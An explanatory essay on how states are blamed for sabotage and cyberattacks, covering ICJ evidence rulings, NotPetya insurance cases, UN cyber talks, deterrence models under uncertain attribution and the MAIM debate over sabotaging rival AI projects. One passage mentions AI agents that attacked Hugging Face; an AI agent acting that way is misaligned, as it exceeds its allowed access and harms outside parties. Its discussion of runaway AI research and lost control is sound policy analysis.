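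On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Forty-five men died. Three weeks later the British navy swept the strait without Albania's permission and found a newly laid field of German mines.

Britain accused Albania of arranging for two Yugoslav warships to lay mines off the Albanian coast. Its main witness, an officer named Kovacic, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers a few days before the explosions. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice found that his account, even if true, would not prove that the ships had laid the mines there. Albania's alliance with Yugoslavia was not proof either. The judges wrote that a charge this grave required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here", and they left the minelayers unidentified.

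Albania lost anyway, because the court found that it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn shipping. The Albanians had been watching the strait so closely that they fired on passing ships. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. In January 1949 the court's experts had a small ship sail past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night with its lights out, and observers on the shore saw and heard it clearly. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested about the British sweep but never about the mines.

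The judges relied on inference because any direct proof would have been on the coast, which Albania alone controlled. They required the inferences to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". An editorial comment published that year, *Corfu Channel Case*, observed that the same kind of evidence would not have been enough to convict Albania or Yugoslavia of taking part, and that in practice the burden of proof had shifted to Albania. The comment is right about this effect, although the court denied shifting the burden.

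This gives the victims of sabotage a second way to hold a state responsible. A government that cannot prove who ordered a fire may be able to prove that another state knew about the plot and let it go ahead. Russia's reported protection of the Daltons' suspected leader might one day support such a case, though protecting a man is not the same as knowing his plans. Knowledge is harder to prove after a cyberattack, because a government may not know that somebody is misusing a rented server on its territory, and the judges said that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge. The victim can make this easier by telling the government about the server. South Africa's delegate said in July that a state notified in this way must take reasonable steps, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript.

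The court also ruled that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, yet it still used the mines found in the sweep as evidence. A state that broke into a suspect's network for evidence might hope that the court would accept it too, but the ICJ has not decided such a case.

In the Nicaragua case, the judges had to establish the facts without the United States, which had withdrawn from the proceedings. They gave little weight to press reports by themselves, noting that many reports of the same event may come from one source. They gave more weight to statements officials made against their own government's interest. They also heard a former CIA analyst, who testified for Nicaragua. The warning about press reports applies equally to modern sabotage, since ten newspapers reporting that Russia ordered a fire may all be relying on one briefing.

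In a later case, the United States was the accuser. During the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, on 16 October 1987. In April 1988, the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine near Bahrain. The United States blamed Iran both times and destroyed Iranian oil platforms within days, claiming self-defence. Iran sued the United States over the destruction of the platforms.

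The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003) reports that the American evidence about the missile was insufficient. Both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time, so proof that Iran had laid other mines did not establish that it had laid the one at issue. The Americans had found moored mines in the same area whose serial numbers matched Iranian ones. The judges called this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive.

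Iran had certainly been attacking ships. The American Society of International Law cites reports that Iranian forces carried out more than a third of roughly 550 attacks in that war, but by that count others carried out most of them. Estonia's public reason for blaming Russia for the Milrem fire was that it resembled earlier attacks. In The Hague, that resemblance would have been no stronger as proof than the American serial numbers were.

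It is not settled exactly how much proof a sabotage case needs. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* separates the burden of proof, meaning which side has to prove a fact, from the standard, meaning how much evidence is enough. Whoever alleges an attack has the burden of proving it, but the article finds the standard unclear, at least when a state says it acted in self-defence. In the Oil Platforms case, Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court had not stated a standard, though she thought there was general agreement that graver charges need stronger evidence. In the Bosnian case, the judges asked for "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. An arson attack that killed nobody is a lesser charge and should need less evidence, though how much less is unclear.

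### Prosecutors and ministers

Most accusations of sabotage will never reach the ICJ, which can hear a case only if both states have agreed in some form. The United States, Russia and China have not accepted its general authority. Other people therefore judge most accusations, and they answer different questions.

| Who decides | The question | How sure they must be | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
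| International Court of Justice | Did a state break its obligations? | No fixed standard, but very sure for grave charges | A binding judgment |
| Criminal court | Did this person commit a crime? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, if the accused is in custody |
| Intelligence agency | Who was probably behind it? | No threshold; it states a probability and its confidence | Advice to its government |
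| Government | Should we accuse a state openly? | Whatever it chooses | Sanctions, expulsions or nothing |
| Insurer, then a civil court | Does the policy cover the loss? | Usually, more likely than not | The victim gets paid or does not |

An American indictment carries more weight than a press statement but less than a verdict. A grand jury needs only probable cause to approve it, and the accused foreign officers usually stay in their own country, so no court tests the evidence. But the prosecutors have to describe particular acts by named people and be ready to prove them if one of the accused is ever arrested abroad.

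Governments prefer to accuse other states jointly with allies. In June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not realistically recover their files by paying. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and several allies supported them within days. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

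A joint accusation makes retaliation against any one accuser harder, but it can look better supported than it is, because several governments may have relied on intelligence from one of them. Differences in the governments' wording can be more informative than the joint accusation itself. When Western governments complained in July 2021 about the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email servers, the United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, while the European Union said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory.

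In July, Costa Rica asked at the UN for practices that would help people distinguish technical, political and legal attribution. These would help newspaper readers as well as diplomats, because ministers who say that Russia "was behind" a fire seldom specify whether they mean that Russia ordered it, paid for it or merely welcomed it.

### What the insurers decided about NotPetya

Attribution can also cost the victim money. NotPetya damaged tens of thousands of computers at Merck, an American drug company that put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Merck had property insurance against all kinds of risks, including loss of data, but several insurers refused to pay. They said Russia was responsible, and the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

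A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. Both held that the exclusion referred to military action, so it did not apply to an attack on a company that sold accounting software, even if a hostile government had launched it. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether Russia was behind NotPetya. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

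Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members that from 31 March 2023 their standalone cyber policies had to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a state's security or ability to function. Under this rule, a Russian intrusion that wrecked one AI company's training run would probably still be insured, but one that also shut down a country's electricity might not be.

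Lloyd's also required the policies to explain how the two sides would decide which state was responsible. Model clauses written for the market in 2021 relied first on attribution by the government of the country where the damaged computers were. If that government took unreasonably long or never named anyone, the insurer could try to prove who was responsible with other evidence. A public accusation, which ministers make partly for diplomatic reasons, could therefore cause a company in their own country to lose its insurance payout. Companies may start to lobby against accusations, though there is no good public evidence that any has.

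These rules concern cyber insurance. The owner of a data centre that burned down would claim on its property insurance. Exclusions for war, terrorism and sabotage vary between property policies.

### Why governments keep their evidence secret

Governments have good reasons to keep evidence secret. Publishing it can expose its source, as it would have in the Sony case. Some of the evidence may also belong to an ally, and intelligence services share information on the understanding that nobody passes it on without permission. And once a government has shown the public overwhelming proof of an attack, people will ask how it is going to respond, so a government that doesn't want a confrontation may prefer to leave some doubt.

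A government can also use secrecy to hide weak evidence. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it is withholding details to protect an informer or because it has little evidence.

A group of experts from twenty governments, including Russia and the United States, agreed at the UN in 2015 on a non-binding recommendation that accusations against states "should be substantiated". Britain and France have since said that international law does not oblige them to publish their evidence.

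A state can withhold documents even from an international court. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce some of its naval orders, and the court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. In the Bosnian genocide case, Serbia produced records of its Supreme Defence Council with parts blacked out. Judge Al-Khasawneh thought the court should have demanded the full documents and, if Serbia refused, drawn inferences more freely. He was right, at least when the accused state holds the only copies, because otherwise it could defeat a claim by withholding the evidence that would prove it.

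### An independent body to name the attacker

Several people have proposed moving attribution from governments to other bodies. In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an independent organisation that would investigate cyberattacks and publish its evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear programmes. The same year, researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed a consortium of academics and technical specialists with no government members, so that no state could control its findings.

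The nearest precedent comes from chemical weapons. In 2018 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Two years later, without Syria's cooperation, its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, but the report was public, so anyone could judge its argument.

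The objections to a similar body for sabotage are serious:

- It would lack the best evidence, because governments that refuse to publish their secrets would hardly hand them to an international staff.
- It would struggle to look neutral. Security companies in the United States, Russia and China have the necessary skills, but each side distrusts the other's companies.
- Victims might not let it in. Companies often hide intrusions, and an AI developer would not want outsiders copying records from the network that holds its model weights.
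- A state could use it to cause delay. The accused would ask everyone to wait for the report.

The Nord Stream case shows how politics can affect whether an international inquiry takes place at all. In March 2023 Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an independent international inquiry into the explosions. The proposal failed because only Russia, China and Brazil voted for it, while the other twelve members abstained. Several of those that abstained said the national investigations should finish first. That was reasonable, but some of these governments would probably have welcomed an international inquiry if they had expected it to blame Russia.

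The most serious of these objections to the plan is that an independent body would lack secret evidence. It could still check whether a government's published reasons support its conclusion, and it could examine a company's records in confidence, as METR did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But METR got good results because OpenAI cooperated, which a hostile intelligence service would not do. An independent body could therefore often confirm how an attack happened and rule out some suspects, but it could seldom prove who ordered the attack.

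### The UN talks and the Tallinn Manual in 2026

The UN's permanent forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, has no power to investigate an attack, and UN members are not about to create a body that can. The forum held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes it as the successor to more than two decades of temporary groups. Its mandate is to advance discussions on subjects such as threats and international law, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

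The members disagree about whether they need new law. Russia wants legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), which reports from the Russian side. The European Union replied in effect that existing law is adequate, and said that more than 100 states had published a position on how it applies, alone or through a regional body. Switzerland, speaking for 33 countries, proposed detailed work on five areas, including state responsibility and states' duty to stop others from misusing their territory.

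Some small states oppose starting treaty negotiations soon because the work would occupy their few staff. Kiribati's delegation had three people, one of whom would have to write the country's position on international law on top of their other work. Kiribati's delegate said that three years of negotiating the UN convention against cybercrime had taken up nearly all her country's capacity and left its networks no better defended.

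A treaty might settle which cyberattacks are unlawful, but a victim would still have to prove who carried one out. The forum works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block any proposal to give it a role in attribution. Its two thematic groups were due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to Global Partners Digital (2026).

Government lawyers rely a good deal on the Tallinn Manual, in which independent specialists explain how existing law applies to cyber operations. The second edition, from 2017, examines the rules of attribution at length. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE) hosts the project, but according to its *Tallinn Manual* page, the book gives only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state. Michael Schmitt, who directed the second edition, is also directing the third, according to the University of Reading. Work on the third edition was continuing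 in June 2025, when the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced a contribution on settling cyber disputes peacefully. It does not appear to have been published yet.

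## What does doubt about the attacker do to deterrence?

A state that will never face a court may still hold back from sabotage because it fears retaliation. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* makes the usual argument that a victim who cannot establish who was responsible cannot punish anyone, so the next attack is hard to deter.

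Partial doubt also weakens deterrence. Suppose a rival would gain 30 units of value from wrecking a data centre and lose 50 if the victim retaliated. If the victim is certain to identify the rival and retaliate, the rival ends up 20 worse off by attacking. If the chance is only one in two, the expected loss from retaliation falls to 25, so the rival expects to gain 5. The victim can compensate by threatening harsher retaliation, but that would make punishing the wrong state a worse mistake.

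### Weighing the suspects

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Investigators take the probability of each suspect's guilt before the evidence and multiply it by the chance that this suspect's attack would have produced such evidence. Then they divide each result by the total for all the suspects. With states A and B, a domestic group D, and evidence E, the probability that A is guilty is:

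P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ (P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | B) × P(B) + P(E | D) × P(D))

P(A) is the probability of A's guilt before the evidence, and P(E | A) is the probability of finding the evidence if A attacked.

Suppose somebody has attacked an AI company. Investigators think, based on motive and past conduct, that A is 60% likely to be responsible, B 30% and the domestic group 10%. They then find that the code resembles A's earlier programs, and estimate that such code would appear in 80% of A's attacks, 20% of B's and 10% of the group's.

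| Suspect | Before the evidence | Chance of such code | Product | After the evidence | If B imitates A in 70% of its attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 60% | 80% | 0.48 | 87% | 69% |
| State B | 30% | 20% | 0.06 | 11% | 30% |
| Domestic group | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 1% |

The products add up to 0.55, so the probability that A was responsible is 0.48 divided by 0.55, or about 87%. If B is known to put A-like code into 70% of its attacks, B's product rises to 0.21 and the total to 0.70, so A's probability falls to 69%. B's returns to its original 30%, because the code now barely helps to tell A from B. A's is still above its original 60%, but only because the code makes the domestic group less likely.

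Once investigators know that an attacker imitates other states, they have to consider whether it planted each clue. If it can imitate five states, the evidence against all five gets weaker, even though nothing about those states or the code has changed. Each of them can also answer an accusation by blaming the imitator. After the forgery in Olympic Destroyer, for example, code that looked North Korean was weaker evidence against North Korea.

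Evidence that is hard for B to fake restores much of the certainty. Suppose investigators also find working habits that appear in 80% of A's attacks, 5% of B's and 10% of the group's. The probability that A was responsible then rises to 97%, provided the two clues are independent. If B's imitators copy the habits whenever they copy the code, the habits add little certainty.

The rule is exact, but its inputs are estimates. An analyst who started with a 30% probability for A and 60% for B would reach only 65% for A from the same code, even without any imitation.

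### Attackers who hide behind one another

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a model in which attackers know that the victim reasons in this way. The model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to strike. That attacker knows what it would gain and decides whether to strike. The defender then sees either nothing unusual or a warning that points, more or less reliably, to one of the suspects. The warning represents everything the defender has learned, including the code, the servers and the choice of target. The defender then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

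Retaliation brings the defender a benefit, *y*, but the defender also loses 1 if the state it hits is innocent. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is a quarter, the defender has to be more than 75% sure. In the example above, such a defender would punish A if it were 87% sure of A's guilt but not if it were 69% sure, so B's imitation protects A as well as B.

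The defender can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker or see an attack where there was none. In 1998 the US Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for intrusions that came through Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that it suspected Russia of trying to hack its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate an attack.

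The main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others to attack more. Suppose, with the same three suspects, that the code resembles B's and would appear in 80% of B's attacks and 10% of anyone else's. B is then 77% likely to be guilty, and a defender that needs 75% certainty retaliates. If A starts attacking twice as often, the probability of A's guilt before considering the code rises from 60% to 75%, and B's falls from 30% to 19%. The same code now makes B only 65% likely to be guilty, so the defender does not retaliate. B has a reason to attack more because it faces less risk of retaliation.

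Baliga and colleagues prove that the attackers settle at a single set of attack rates instead of escalating endlessly, because suspicion depends on how often each one attacks compared with the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, none would escape suspicion more easily than before.

They use the result to criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy for concentrating on Russia and China. A government that ignores lesser attackers encourages them, and their attacks then make it easier for Russia and China to hide their own.

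The model also predicts that false flags will imitate states that attack often and whose attacks are easy to recognise. Russian hackers imitated North Korea and Iran, which fits the prediction. But these are only two cases, the disguise failed in both, and the Russians may just have used whatever code and servers they could get. Nord Stream may be another case in which a notorious suspect gave the attackers cover. If the German prosecutors are right, suspicion of Russia gave the yacht's crew time, though nobody has shown that the crew were counting on it.

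### When better detection backfires

A victim that notices more attacks usually deters more of them. In the model, this is always true if the newly noticed attacks are as easy to trace as the ones it already noticed. Better detection can weaken deterrence when the newly noticed attacks are unusually hard to trace. Baliga and colleagues show this with an invented example in which Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

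At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, another third look Israeli, and the rest are unmistakably Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. When an attack looks Israeli, Israel is 76% likely to be responsible, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Then Iran improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. If nobody changed their behaviour, an attack that looked Saudi would now have only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia no longer fears punishment and attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which makes evidence against Israel unreliable too, so Iran also stops retaliating against Israel. Both Israel and Saudi Arabia then attack whenever they can,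 despite Iran's better detection.

Deterrence weakens here because hard-to-trace attacks get confused with ones that Iran could trace before. If the newly noticed attacks had not resembled any particular attacker's work, Iran could have left them unanswered and kept punishing the others. An AI developer that learns to detect calculations spoiled by sabotage like fast16 therefore doesn't weaken deterrence just because it can't tell who spoiled them. It could weaken deterrence if the sabotage resembled the work of a state that wasn't responsible.

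A better clue can also weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but they can find it in only some North Korean attacks. Finding the code proves that North Korea attacked, but when investigators don't find it, they start to doubt an alarm that would previously have been enough for the United States to retaliate. In the paper's example, North Korea goes from attacking a quarter of the time to a third.

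A defender can limit these problems by settling its policy in advance. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three authors, recommends retaliating hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. An example in their later paper compares a defender that decides case by case with one that can commit itself beforehand. The defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is middling or strong. The one that can commit does best to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence.

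These results depend on attackers knowing fairly well what the defender can detect, which is doubtful when the defender keeps its methods secret. The model also assumes that punishing the right state is always worth something to the defender, and it leaves out retaliation by the guilty state. A government facing a nuclear power may worry more about retaliation than about blaming the wrong country.

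### Victims who keep quiet

A victim may know who attacked it and still say nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) examines this choice through a "blame game", in which an attacker decides whether to strike and the victim then decides whether to blame it. The attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, for example by leading to sanctions or a counterattack. The victim may or may not be able to tell whether the attacker is vulnerable.

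A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always accuses it. If the victim knows that blame cannot hurt the attacker, it speaks only when silence would cost more than an accusation it can't back up. A victim that is unsure has to gamble. It should accuse if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable is above

(C − n) ÷ (g + C)

where *g* is what the victim gains from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* is what it loses from blaming an invulnerable one, and *n* is the cost of staying silent. If *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1, the victim needs a probability above 50%. If public anger raises *n* to 4, 20% is enough. The damage from the attack doesn't appear in the formula, because the victim has suffered it whatever it says afterwards. In practice heavy damage probably matters through *n*, since it makes silence harder to defend.

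Deterrence can survive a good deal of doubt when the punishment is heavy compared with the gain. Suppose the victim will accuse only if it knows, and a vulnerable attacker would gain 10 from the attack and lose 50 if blamed. The attacker should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the victim knows.

Better attribution does nothing to deter an attacker that blame can't hurt. Russia's behaviour in Estonia seems to fit this pattern. Less than seven weeks after the Estonian government blamed Russia for the Milrem fire, there was an attempt on Threod Systems, which Estonia also blamed on Russia. These two attacks are weak evidence, since nobody knows how many there would have been without the accusation.

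Edwards and colleagues also warn that if one state can tell who is attacking it and its rival can't, the rival may expect to be attacked and decide to strike first. Peace would be more stable if both sides were good at attribution. An accident or a third party can also break the peace if the victim wrongly blames a rival and that rival then retaliates.

Their main historical example is Syria, which they say did not immediately acknowledge Israel's destruction of a nuclear facility under construction, let alone blame Israel. Syria had no good way to retaliate, so an accusation would only have made it look weak. But on the day of the raid, in September 2007, Syria's state news agency reported that Israeli aircraft had entered Syrian airspace and dropped munitions. Syria did conceal what the target was, but it had an obvious reason to hide a secret reactor.

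The cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because nobody measured beforehand how much silence or an accusation would harm the victim. Whichever the victim chose, one can always say afterward that it must have been the less harmful option. The model is more useful as a warning not to take a victim's silence as a sign of ignorance. It also considers only one suspect, so it cannot be used to choose among several.

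### Does the public demand retaliation?

In the blame game, public anger pushes a government to make an accusation. Edwards and colleagues think this happened in 2016, when the United States publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee amid growing criticism of its inaction. President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work. But anger over a serious intrusion does not always force a response. The United States did not publicly retaliate after Chinese hackers stole the personal information of 21.5 million people from its personnel records.

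In the model, silence harms a government more when it knows who is responsible, because people ask why a powerful country does not respond. Edwards and colleagues assume this effect rather than measure it, and their two American cases do not show how many people wanted retaliation, or what kind they wanted. People may also want a government to name the culprit without wanting it to retaliate.

If the assumption is right, doubt about the culprit gives a government some time before it has to respond. Sabotage that delays a training run would usually kill nobody, and at first there might be no obvious culprit. The government could probably keep quiet about it for weeks without much public pressure, although the company's investors might be less patient. An attack that set data centres on fire or caused hospitals to fail would be harder to ignore.

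### Larger attacks and better-known attackers

Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution improves with the scale of the attack. A large operation takes more people and preparation, so it leaves more traces, and the damage gives the victim a reason to spend more on finding out who did it. Edwards and colleagues summarise his conclusion as saying that deterrence works for high-value targets, while defence is the better investment for less valuable ones.

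If he is right, the many small intrusions that go unpunished are weak evidence that states could get away with a big one. A leading AI training site is a high-value target, so a state that followed the logic of MAIM would be attacking the kind of place where the victim would investigate hardest. His argument is a good answer to the claim that attribution problems make deterrence hopeless. It also qualifies the two models, in which the victim's ability to identify the attacker does not grow with the damage.

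But a small operation can do great damage, especially if hackers have good AI tools. A few hired men with petrol leave roughly the same traces whether they burn a shed or a building full of scarce processors, although the police will investigate the more expensive fire more thoroughly. Long preparation doesn't always expose an attacker either, as the XZ Utils backdoor showed. Lindsay's argument also depends on the victim knowing that there was an attack. The makers of fast16 chose a very valuable target, yet outsiders took 21 years to understand what the program did.

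The broad record fits his argument but does not prove it. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* notes that no catastrophic nationwide cyberattack has occurred, while low-level activity, particularly from Russia and China, continues. It is unclear whether deterrence measures have reduced the number or severity of attacks. Fear of punishment may explain why nobody has tried a much larger attack, but states may also have had little to gain from one.

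Slow attribution weakens deterrence even when it is correct. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that knowing who attacked is not enough, and that the time and knowledge needed for a full analysis discourage states from relying on punishment. An attacker can more easily disbelieve a threat to retaliate six months later, after the world's attention has moved on.

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* warns against thinking only of answering one cyberattack with another, because governments have a much broader range of tools to discourage attacks. Good defences do not depend on attribution. An AI developer that saves its work often and keeps spare equipment reduces what any saboteur can achieve, whether he works for state A, state B or nobody. In the blame game, these measures would not stop an attacker that blame can't hurt, because it loses nothing by attacking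 and any gain is enough. But real sabotage takes money, trained people and access that the attacker may be able to use only once, so reducing the gain should put off at least some attackers.

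## Would a state sabotage a rival's AI project to stop it gaining a decisive lead?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, three Americans argued that the leading states should leave their most ambitious AI projects open to sabotage, because this would discourage every state from racing ahead (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

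### The argument for MAIM

Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate or destroy its rivals.
2. The rivals would see the project coming before it succeeded.
3. They could sabotage it fairly easily.
4. Each state therefore holds back, because it expects the others to wreck any bid for dominance.

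They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A developer that managed this might turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. It might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other country, including its allies.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures that a worried rival could take. The right-hand column shows what the victim would probably know about the culprit.

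| Measure | What the rival does | What the victim would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Learns what the project is doing and how far it has got | Nothing, if the spying goes well |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to make the finished model disappointing | Perhaps not even that there was an attack |
| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupts cooling or power | That there was an attack, but not always whose |
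| Physical strike | Destroys data centres | Usually who did it, and soon |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI | Who is making the threat |

They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also propose building big data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that a worried government can tell a dangerous project from one used to answer customers' questions.

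MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, though critics complained that they could not tell which was meant. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance whether or not anyone plans for it, and that governments should turn this sabotage into an orderly system of threats.

### Would a lead be decisive?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. They argue that AI may improve without a sudden jump, that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and that nuclear weapons would probably still work. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off any network, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable its missiles might leave dozens of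 warheads ready to launch.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute that advises the government, also expects slow and uneven progress. He points out that even if a very clever machine comes up with a scientific discovery, people still have to test it and manufacture the product. The experts who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagreed on whether AI that matched human abilities would upset the nuclear balance.

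Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at his centre, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* in September 2025. They say that a gap of a few months in today's race is a poor guide to the gap after one side has automated its research, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that the AI companies' own plans will fail.

Nobody can settle this dispute yet, but a government will act on its beliefs about a rival's project, which may be wrong. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that using AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney says that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If both are right, China currently has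 little reason to sabotage an American project on these grounds, though one startling result could change that.

A rival could also steal the model. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", and use this to show that sabotage would be easy. But if a rival can copy the leader's model whenever it likes, the leader never gets far ahead, and the rival has less need for sabotage. Their best reply would be that China has fewer processors and might fall behind even with the same models, a point Delaney mentions.

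### Could a rival see it coming?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states warn their rivals not to start an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without people. If a state crossed this red line, a rival would be justified in acting. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which is long enough to respond.

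David Abecassis disagrees in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants the world to halt the most advanced AI development. He thinks a recursion might go too fast for a rival to notice and respond, and that waiting for it leaves almost no room for error. AI systems are also taking over research gradually. Each step looks much like the last, so a state can approach a recursion without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to act.

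Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a foreign spy has even less information. Inspections would help, but Abecassis considers the proposal for them circular. States are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening to sabotage a rival that crosses the red line, but without inspections they cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly argues that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down.

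These are reasonable examples of vague threats, but they concern events that both sides would notice, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. There may be no definite time or place at which a company's AI systems stop needing their human colleagues. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can see. The drawback is that governments would be threatening projects that might be years away from endangering anyone, and delaying the benefits of AI.

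### Would sabotage work?

The case that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop it gaining a decisive lead is fairly strong at present. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars, give off a lot of heat and stand above ground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues say that building a data centre underground would take years longer and cost far more, and that insiders and hackers could still get at it.

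Abecassis doubts that any of this would stop a determined state. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference early and go back to a saved copy. He notes that even Stuxnet affected only a small share of the centrifuges it could have reached. He thinks malicious code would do no better against several companies running different kinds of processors, because some of them would switch off the power. In exercises he has taken part in, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He admits this is a small sample, and the exercises themselves determined how well the sabotage worked.

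*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's response to the original paper, argues that the threat of physical attack is not credible either. As Mazarr restates the argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The two camps are partly discussing different results. Sabotage seems able to delay a project but unlikely to end it, and whether a delay is enough depends on how far behind the saboteur is. If China trails by six months and its sabotage delays the Americans by six months, their lead disappears even though their project survives. Russia, which has no comparable AI industry, would only gain time. It would have to repeat the sabotage indefinitely or turn to something more drastic. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position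 might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

Sabotage may also get harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could already use proven technology to build data centres that protect AI models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. These data centres would run finished models, so they would not protect a training run, and their computer security would not stop a missile strike. Still, if such designs spread, the more covert measures on the ladder would be the first to stop working.

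### Would the threat hold anyone back?

Rehman and colleagues argue that even effective sabotage might not deter a rival from pursuing its AI project, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked, so it may as well try.

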